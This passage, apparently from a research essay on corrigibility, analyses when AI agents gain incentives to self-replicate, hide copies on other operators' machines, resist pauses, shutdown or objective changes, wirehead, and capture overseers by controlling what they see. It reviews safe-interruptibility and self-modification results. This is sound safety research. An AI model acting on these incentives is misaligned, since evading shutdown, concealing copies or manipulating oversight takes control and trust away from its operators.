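With G at 100 and c at 10, an agent whose copies each succeed half the time should run three, because the third adds a net 2.5 and a fourth would lose 3.75. If copies succeed 95% of the time, the agent should run only one. It should also run only one if they succeed 11% of the time, because a second would lose 0.21.

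The actions the copies take matter as well as their number. In an example from Wolfe and colleagues, a stable action gives an average reward of 10 with little variation, and a noisy one gives an average of 5 with a lot of variation. A single copy should take the stable action. With two copies, the better result averages about 11 if both take the stable action, 20 if they take one each, and 22 if both take the noisy one. A bad result from one copy does no harm if the other does well, so two copies can take more risk than one.

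The learning algorithm estimates cost by learning a value for each individual action and adding these up. It estimates success by learning a value for each combination of actions, because the average best result can't be calculated from each action's average result. Each copy learns to do the task as well as it can, as though the others weren't there.

The researchers tested this in a small grid with three bridges: one short and narrow, one long and wide, and one in between. At the start, the agent could send up to three copies, which crossed without communicating. Random noise sometimes pushed them sideways and off the bridge. After 7,500 training runs, the agent sent one copy when there was no noise. It sent more as noise increased and fewer as the penalty for each step rose. When noise and the penalty were both high, it went back to sending one copy, since even three couldn't reliably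 get across.

When several copies could use the same bridge, the agent usually sent all three over the short one, because whether one copy fell did not affect the others. In another version, one randomly chosen bridge was broken in each run, and every copy on it failed. The agent then spread its copies over at least two bridges. Its return was up to 12 times that of a standard multi-agent method, although that method had clearly not finished learning in the time allowed.

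These agents had no off-switch, but if they did, they would count it as another source of failure. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and each copy has an independent 2% chance of being shut down at each step. One copy finishes 67% of the time, and at least one of two finishes 89% of the time. An agent that cares only about finishing the job would make the second copy. It would also have a reason to run that copy on a machine controlled by a different operator, just as the bridge-crossing agent avoided putting every copy on one bridge.

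### How copying changes what an agent learns

Copying can also distort an agent's evidence about the world. Researchers have described this problem online using an anthropic Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent's state and action determine the chances of each next state. In the anthropic version, an action can lead to several next states at once, each occupied by a different copy. The researchers then ask what a randomly chosen copy will remember.

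The main example has two states, called red and blue here, and three actions. "Flip" sends a robot to red or blue with equal chance. "Copy red" turns a robot in the red state into two and does not affect a robot in the blue state. "Copy blue" duplicates a robot only if it is in the blue state.

Suppose 100 robots flip, and 50 land in each state. If they all then choose "copy red", there are 100 robots in red and 50 in blue, so two-thirds of the robots remember that flipping led to red. If they all choose "copy blue" instead, only a third remember this. Robots that keep alternating between flipping and copying will find the same proportions among their memories of earlier flips, even though the physical chance of landing in red is always a half.

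This breaks an assumption of ordinary learning, that an action's result can depend on what came before it but not on what the agent does next. Here, the apparent chance of red depends on which state the robots copy afterwards, so no single set of transition probabilities fits both policies. If a robot estimated the chance of red at 2/3 while copying reds and then switched to copying blues, its predictions would be wrong, even though the flip had not changed.

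If there are finitely many states and the robots don't choose their actions, a corrected set of probabilities can describe what a typical robot sees in the long run. Even then, the share of robots that remember a particular early move can change from step to step. In a smaller example, a robot in state 0 always moves to state 1, and a robot in state 1 always becomes two robots, one in each state. Starting from one robot in state 0, half the robots alive after two steps remember that the first move out of state 1 led back to state 1. After three steps the share is two-thirds, and it eventually settles at about 62%.

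Under the proposed remedy, the agent plans as if the environment had guessed its policy in advance, and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result. The remedy's proponent conjectured that a typical robot would then do about as well as possible, but said this still needed to be checked.

An agent that averages over its copies could exploit the distortion. If red gives a reward of 1 and blue gives 0, the average reward from a flip is 1/2. But if a robot always copies itself after red, the average reward remembered across the resulting population is 2/3. A participant in another online discussion endorsed a plan like this, expecting to experience a better world by committing to make an extra copy whenever something good happened. The extra copies would add memories of good events without making those events more likely.

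### Copies that cannot tell which they are

Right after copying, two copies with the same memories and observations can't tell which is which. Game theorists have long studied an equivalent problem, imperfect recall, in which a player has forgotten something it once knew. In the extreme case, called absentmindedness, the player can't tell whether it has already faced the present decision. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that a team whose members can't communicate can be treated as one player with imperfect recall. A set of copies is such a team, so it can be treated the same way.

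In one of their examples, the player may meet the same decision up to three times and must choose each time whether to continue or exit. Exiting at the third meeting pays 10, continuing all three times pays 1, and exiting earlier pays nothing. The player might be one robot that loses its memory after each decision, or three copies that act in turn without knowing their order. A rule that always exits earns 0, and one that always continues earns 1. If the player continues with probability x, its expected payoff is

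x³ + 10x²(1 − x),

which is highest when x is 20/27, or about 74%. The payoff is then 1.83. An ordinary agent never needs to randomise in a problem like this, but identical copies do, because it is the only way for them to act differently.

A copy can also settle on a rule that is far from the best but that it can't improve by changing a single choice. If all three copies always exit, one that considers continuing just once still expects a reward of zero, because two of them must continue to reach the 10. Tewolde and colleagues still aim for rules that are stable in this sense, because finding the best rule is computationally hard in general. A commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems. Across 61 test problems, regret matching methods reached stable points much faster than standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and their solutions were at least as good.

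This uncertainty can also affect time consistency. Orseau's agent may want to benefit only the slot it occupies now. After copying, though, neither copy can tell whether it is in that slot, so each will act to benefit both slots. The original has to plan for this, just as an agent with changing preferences has to plan for what its later selves will do.

Sometimes people want an AI not to know which copy it is. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a safety test in simulation, which is informative only if the agent can't distinguish the test from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests. *The Artificial Self* argues more broadly that AIs have different strategic considerations from humans, even with the same goals, because people can copy, edit and simulate them without their knowledge.

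### Whose shutdown ends the run?

Using fixed weights on shutdown times has so far meant assuming one agent with one shutdown. Thornley measures a trajectory's length by the number of steps before shutdown, but that number is ambiguous when the agent has copies. Suppose an agent copies itself at the end of step 2, and operators stop the original after step 5 and the copy after step 10. The trajectory's "length" could then mean four different things.

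| What counts as the length | Length here | What the agent may still pay to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Steps run by the original | 5 | Any other copy |
| Steps until the last copy stops | 10 | Any copy, provided another runs at least as long |
| Steps run by all copies together | 13 | The more productive copies at the expense of others |
| How long the world's history lasts | Set by the world | Every copy, if the world continues after shutdown |

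The last reading, from *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, states Thornley's rule in terms of the length of histories and of the world. This makes no difference in a gridworld that ends when the agent stops. But in an office that stays open after the robot is switched off, a history in which the robot stops on Monday can be the same length as one in which it runs until Friday. The rule then allows the agent to prefer running until Friday and to accept a loss to do so, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

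Counting only the original's own steps leaves a different gap. Suppose copy A can give up one paperclip to block the shutdown of copy B, which would then make five more. However long A runs, the world ends up with four more paperclips. An agent that cares about paperclips and satisfies Neutrality for its own length is therefore required, not just permitted, to protect B.

That gap closes if the agent counts until the last copy stops and operators always stop every copy together, because blocking the shutdown then gains the agent only a longer run. But operators then can't switch off one faulty copy and leave the rest working. Counting the steps of all copies together would let them do this more often, but each copy would have to keep track of how long the others had run.

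Each of these readings also requires a rule for what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* points out that even today a "single" AI agent often consists of multiple instances based on several models, and that AIs can merge as well as split. If two copies merge after running for 5 and 8 steps, the definition of a trajectory doesn't specify how long the merged agent has run.

### Are copies of a neutral agent neutral?

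Thornley accepts that his rule alone doesn't stop an agent from creating others. The agent will do so if it looks good enough at every possible run length. But he gives reasons not to worry too much. An exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, and making one only requires copying a long list of parameters. Making a capable agent that resists shutdown would probably require training. The original agent would then have the problem of getting the new one to do what it wanted, and people could watch for that training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

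This argument is persuasive about where a dangerous agent would come from. But if each exact copy is neutral only about how long it runs itself, ten such copies could each have a reason to protect the other nine. The number of copies matters even if none of them resists. If operators have an independent 1% chance of failing to reach each copy, they have a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 copies.

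Thornley's other reason is that a neutral agent won't give anything up to create its copies in secret, so people will probably notice and can step in. This holds if the only benefit of secrecy is a later shutdown. But if operators delete unauthorised copies and leave the original running, secrecy also protects the copy's work, and a neutral agent may hide the copy as it would any other plan that people might block. Operators could remove that benefit by also shutting down the original whenever they find an unauthorised copy.

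## How should pauses and changes to the agent enter the sum?

Whether a pause lowers the value an agent places on a future reward depends on whether its discount function counts the paused steps. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.99 is about to collect a reward of 100 when its operators pause it for 50 steps. If it discounts by calendar time, the reward is now worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5, so the agent would give up as much as 39.5 in reward to avoid the pause. If it counts only the steps when it is running, the pause doesn't lower the reward's value, provided the reward is still available afterward.

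Many rewards aren't delayed when the agent is paused. Suppose instead that the reward of 100 arrives on a fixed date 50 steps away, and that the agent only has to be running on that date to receive it.

| Reward | Clock | Value if the agent keeps running | Value if operators pause it for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the agent | Calendar | 100 | 60.5 |
| Waits for the agent | Own | 100 | 100 |
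| Arrives on a fixed date | Calendar | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Arrives on a fixed date | Own | 60.5 | 100 |

In the last row, the agent would give up as much as 39.5 in reward to be paused, because the steps it skips don't count as delay. It would prefer the pause even to working while it waited, unless the work yielded at least 1 per step. An own-clock agent therefore doesn't resist pauses that only postpone its work, but it has a motive to be paused when rewards are low, even though people might want it to do something then.

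A pause can also leave an agent less able to do its job, which neither clock measures. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that remembers recent traffic and steers around it. A pilot or a safety system sometimes took over the steering. During these overrides, the drone's memory kept updating with observations that resulted from maneuvers it hadn't chosen. When the drone regained control, its memory held less usable information about its task and it was more likely to collide. The best of three memory designs that took account of the interruption cut these later collisions by 74% compared with the standard design. An agent that expected to crash after each override would have a reason to avoid overrides whichever clock it used, so making the return to control safer also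 weakens a motive to resist.

### Mixing the two clocks

An agent can use both clocks. It can discount for impatience at each running step, and for the risk that someone deletes it while it is stored on each calendar day. If that risk is h per day, a reward that is n running steps and d days away has the weight δⁿ × (1 − h)ᵈ. With h at 0.001, a 50-day pause alone lowers the value of a reward of 100 to 95.1. Each step or day scales all later rewards by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change as time passes and the agent keeps to its plans.

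An agent can abandon its plan without learning anything new if it applies the same discount factor per running step when planning but per day when acting. Suppose an agent that runs one step a day has a factor of 0.99 and can take a reward of 10 just before a scheduled 50-day pause, or 12 at its first step afterwards. Its planning software counts running steps, so it values the 12 at 11.88 at the time of the choice and plans to wait. If the software that carries out the plan counts days, the 12 is 51 days away and worth only 7.19, so the agent takes the 10.

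A pause can also undo the repair for hyperbolic discounting in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* if the agent counts only the time it is running. In this repair, the agent rewrites itself to add the time since the rewrite to the delay t in 1/(1 + t). Suppose it does this on Monday and operators switch it off until Tuesday. The added time is still zero on Tuesday, so the agent values a reward of 16 that day at 16 and a reward of 30 on Wednesday at 15. It takes the smaller reward, as it would have done without the repair.

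Miller and Yampolskiy consider an extreme case of this problem using Einstein's theory of relativity, under which clocks run at different rates if one moves very fast relative to the other or sits in a much stronger gravitational field. An AGI that wanted to discount by elapsed time would have no absolute measure of it. If an earlier version had bound the AGI to a plan, the AGI might travel near a black hole to change how much time had passed for it, or stay away when it would otherwise have gone. The earlier version would have to plan countermeasures. They also imagine an AGI that sends a clone to another solar system. Less time passes for the clone, so it may want different trade-offs from the original when it returns.

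Suppose the original and its clone both use the repaired hyperbola, and ten years have passed since the rewrite for the original but only two for the clone. The original gives next year's reward 11/12 of the weight of today's, and the clone gives it 3/4. Offered 8 now or 10 next year, the original waits and the clone takes the 8. If both discounted exponentially at the same rate, they would agree, because the ratio between next year's weight and today's wouldn't depend on how much time has passed.

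The argument is correct but hardly needs relativity. A machine would have to travel at about 14% of the speed of light for its clock to run just 1% slow, whereas an operator can stop an agent's own clock completely. A backup restored after eight years in storage is in the same position as the clone, without having travelled. The agent needs one named clock that it uses throughout, not an absolute one. A designer can choose that clock, but the agent then has a motive to tamper with it if a false reading would bring more reward.

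### Is a long pause a shutdown?

Operators who pause an agent to investigate a fault may not know when, or whether, they will restart it. Suppose they restart it with a fixed probability on each day of the pause, and a reward of 100 is available once it restarts.

| Chance of restart per day | Average pause | Value on the calendar clock | Value on the agent's own clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 90.8 | 100 |
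| 2% | 50 days | 66.4 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 days | 9.0 | 100 |
| 0 | Endless | 0 | 0 |

On the calendar clock, the value of the waiting reward falls smoothly towards zero as the pause gets longer, so it matters little whether the designer classes a very long pause as a shutdown. On the agent's own clock, the reward keeps its full value if the pause is certain to end, even after a century, but loses all of it if the pause never ends. Its value therefore depends on the chance that the agent is ever restarted. If that chance is 70%, a reward of 100 is worth 70, and the agent would give up as much as 30 to avoid the pause. A credible promise to restart an own-clock agent would therefore remove much of its reason to resist being paused.

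Under fixed shutdown-time weights, the designer has to decide whether a pause counts as shutdown. If it doesn't, and a pause would make the agent miss a delivery worth 5, the agent loses the 5 however long the rest of its run lasts, so it has a reason to prevent the pause. If a pause does count as shutdown, the agent no longer has that reason, but it also gives no weight to anything after the restart, so it won't spend effort saving work to resume later.

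### What interruptions teach a learner

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions from its training rewards alone, without predicting them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Ignoring the step it takes to go out, a trip would earn 1 without interruptions but earns an average of 0.5 with them, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its designer wanted the boxes carried in.

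Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment. The scheme consists of a rule for when to interrupt, a policy the agent follows while interrupted (such as stepping back from a cliff), and a number θ, the chance that a triggered interruption takes effect at a given step. If I is the chance that the rule triggers an interruption in the current situation, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its usual policy otherwise.

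An agent is safely interruptible if, for any such rule and any interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 while the agent's usual policy still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. After many interruptions, it should act as though there will never be another. θ must start below 1 because an agent that is always stopped at the same place never learns what lies beyond it.

An agent that acts optimally given the interruptions can still avoid them. In one of their examples, with γ at 0.5, the agent can repeat a safe action that gives a reward of 0.9 each time, for a total of 1.8. It can also go to a second state and get a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 2. If interruptions in that state take effect at least half the time and force an action with no reward, the second plan is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes this into account repeats the safe action and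 is never interrupted.

Whether a learner picks up this avoidance depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and a related algorithm called Sarsa both keep an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step they move the estimate towards

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next action).

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best next action, whatever the agent then does, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, which an operator may have forced. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration and a finite environment in which every state remains reachable, and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too, by having it update with an action drawn from its own usual policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property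 for an idealised learner that can handle any deterministic computable environment, so being a very capable learner doesn't by itself rule out this weaker version.

These results describe the limit, and the approach to it can be slow. For the idealised learner, θ is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps, so after a million steps an interruption would still have about a 7% chance of failing at any given step. Operators facing an emergency would want a separate switch that always works.

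The property also depends on how the interruption is carried out. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent that crosses a particular tile has a 50% chance of being interrupted, but it can first step on a button that disables the interruption. Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions that override the agent's action, but not to those in which the environment holds the agent in place. The paper classes both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as unsafe. Policy-gradient methods include PPO and A2C, which Cullen and colleagues used in their gridworlds.

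*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines what each kind of algorithm converges to under any rule that turns the agent's chosen policy into the actions that are executed. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without the rule. Ordinary Sarsa ignores the rule's effect on its present action but counts its effect on later ones, so it tries to disable the off-switch, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarizes the result. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, also try to disable it, and can also learn to avoid triggering the rule, for example by looking harmless to an overseer. The gridworld experimenters had suspected that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different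 one, as Q-learning does. The repaired Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

A learner that ignores interruptions has the same weakness as an agent that plans as though it will survive. Langlois and Everitt note that it won't learn to avoid damaging itself, because a broken arm, like an interruption, changes which actions get executed. It also won't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a robot that is paused for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. They think it may need a completely different solution, since people would want the robot to accept the pause but not be holding a tray of glasses when it starts.

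### The value of being altered

After an interruption the same agent resumes. After a modification, a partly different agent takes over, and the original can judge the result only by the objective it has now. If the chance of modification is m, the agent's future is worth

(1 − m) × (its value if unchanged) + m × (the value its altered successor would bring).

Suppose the agent's future is worth 100 if nobody alters it, a successor's would be worth 60 by the agent's present objective, and m is 10%. The agent's future is then worth 96, and it would give up as much as 4 to rule the change out. For an agent that counts the rewards it receives, shutdown is the case in which the successor's future is worth zero.

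An agent would give up more reward to avoid modification when the risk recurs. With δ at 0.99, a reward of 1 per step and a 1% chance of modification at each step, an agent whose successor would bring 60 has a future worth 80.1. It would give up 19.9 to remove the risk, compared with 49.7 to remove the same risk of shutdown. If people reverse the agent's objective and its successor would bring −50, the agent would give up 74.6 to avoid the change, and would prefer shutdown, which brings 0. Armstrong's indifference designs remove the motive to avoid modification by giving the agent a reward equal to the difference in value between its futures with and without the change.

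An agent that can't prevent a change to itself may plan around it, much as a time-inconsistent agent plans against its later selves. It might spend a budget before its changed successor can, or sign contracts the successor can't cancel.

### Three ways to value a changed future

The formula assumes that the agent uses its present objective to judge its successor and correctly predicts what the successor will do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent can depart from either assumption, with very different results. The paper compares three ways of valuing the future for an agent that can rewrite its own policy or objective at any step.

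A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the objective it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present objective but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent uses its present objective and recognizes that a changed policy will choose differently.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent earns 0.6 per step if it stays as it is. It can rewrite its objective to give the maximum reward of 1 whatever happens. Afterwards it would neglect its work and earn only 0.2 per step, measured by its original objective.

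| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Rewrites its objective |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | 60 | 20 | Refuses |

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a hedonistic agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its objective with a constant. It does so, and then has no reason to win. In the worst case, its only goals are staying switched on and stopping anyone from changing the objective back, which would make it hard to control. Everitt and colleagues add that some hedonistic agents might instead be indifferent to shutdown. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself but may do so by accident, since it can't recognize that damaging its own circuits would affect what it does next.

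The realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its initial policy is optimal under its initial objective, every policy it later adopts chooses equally good actions in the situations it reaches. The objective therefore doesn't need a penalty for self-modification, which would also discourage improvements. The theorem assumes that the agent foresees what each change will do, and it doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win.

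A realistic agent protects its discount function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent that modifies itself only when the change strictly increases value will not choose to alter its objective or its discounting. Time-inconsistent agents are the exception, because they already want their later selves to discount differently. Designers who give an agent too long a horizon should therefore expect it to oppose having the horizon shortened.

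A realistic agent will resist having its original objective corrected, even if that objective is wrong. Everitt and colleagues model only changes an agent makes to itself, but the incentive is the same when its operators make the change. They also point out that an agent whose objective is meant to change as it learns what people want has a reason to switch off that learning and keep its first objective, and that an agent has a reason to stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected reward.

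### When changes are corrections

An agent welcomes a modification when its successor would do better by the agent's present objective, which can happen even if the agent is sure what that objective is. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) analyses how much an agent loses because people can override it, and finds that this loss is always positive only for an agent that sees no corrective value in being overridden. Corrective value can be informational, when an override teaches the agent something about its objective or its performance. It can also be causal, when overseers stop mistakes the agent would have made. An agent convinced that it errs at a fixed rate learns nothing from being stopped, but it may still benefit.

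Suppose a job is worth 100 if the agent does it properly and nothing if it makes a mistake, which happens 10% of the time. Overseers catch 80% of the mistakes and fully correct them. They also step in needlessly in 5% of the runs without a mistake, which reduces the job's value by 20 each time. The job's expected value is 90 without the overseers and 97.1 with them, so the agent would give up as much as 7.1 in value to keep them.

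This motive weakens as the agent improves. If its error rate falls to 1%, the job is worth 99 without overseers and 98.8 with them. The agent prefers to have overseers only if it believes its error rate is above about 1.2%, so overconfidence weakens the motive just as skill does. Operators can lower this threshold by interrupting fewer sound runs. If they interrupt only 1% of them, the agent values oversight until it believes its error rate is below about 0.25%.

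Expecting to make mistakes gives an agent a reason to accept corrections to how it pursues its objective, but not to accept a different objective. An agent that is certain of its objective will count a new one as a loss, however error-prone it thinks it is. To value such a change, it has to be unsure what its objective requires, like the robot in the off-switch game that lets a person decide. That robot's aim of serving the person stays the same and only its beliefs about her interests change, so it has no reason to switch off its own learning.

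If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove this for a version of the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A system that produces a single best guess of her preferences doesn't represent that uncertainty.

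They also find a fault in the usual way of collecting people's preferences, which is to show them two answers and make them pick the better one. Someone who can't rank the two may choose differently on different days, and a robot that assumes she can always rank them will mistake this for error. The more error-prone she seems, the less reason the robot has to defer to her, so letting people answer "I can't compare these" would remove one false reason for ignoring them.

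Even an agent that values correction may prefer to be corrected less often. It can lower m honestly, by working well where people can see it, or dishonestly, by controlling what they see. Clark calls the first trust and the second capture, and points out that overseers may be unable to tell from the agent's behavior which one is happening. The formula for the value of being altered doesn't distinguish them either, because both reduce m.

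### Why neutrality about shutdown does not settle modification

Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) describes the problem Orseau and Armstrong addressed as one part of corrigibility, the wider aim of building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. An interrupted agent resumes its old policy and objective afterwards, so its indifference to interruption is no evidence that it would accept a new objective.

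The same gap exists in Thornley's proposal, which rules out preferences between runs of different lengths, because a modification can leave the length unchanged. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and operators plan to alter it at step 4, after which it would earn only 0.4 per step by its present objective. It can block the change by giving up 0.3 of its reward at step 4. If shutdown comes within the first three steps, both options give the same total. If the run lasts ten steps, accepting the change gives 5.8 and blocking it gives 9.7. Blocking is never worse and sometimes better, so Neutrality requires the agent to block the change, even though it would give up nothing to prevent a shutdown at step 4.

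Operators could avoid this by sending the shutdown signal first, altering the system while it is off, and restarting it as a new agent. If the old agent counts only the rewards it receives, nothing its successor does can change its total. But for a coffee robot that counts states of the world, the future is worth 95 by the old objective if the robot restarts unchanged and 60, through the staff's own efforts, if the operators convert it to making tea. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the conversion, however long its run lasts.

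Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of reward from the task can make up for disobeying it. A designer could give the same priority to an instruction to accept changes, although Benavoli and colleagues don't discuss that case. But an agent with such a priority would also sacrifice any amount of useful work for a slightly better chance of obeying. Holtman warned of the same problem with very large penalties.

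Treating every change as a shutdown also has a drawback, because it shortens the runs. If operators update an agent every night, each run lasts a day, and the agent has no reason to start a job whose reward comes tomorrow. The operators could instead treat the nightly updates as ordinary learning within one long run, as Everitt and colleagues do with Q-learning and Sarsa, whose learning rules are part of a single fixed policy. The agent would then care about tomorrow's job, but it would also care what the next update does to it, and could behave differently during the day to influence what it is taught that night.
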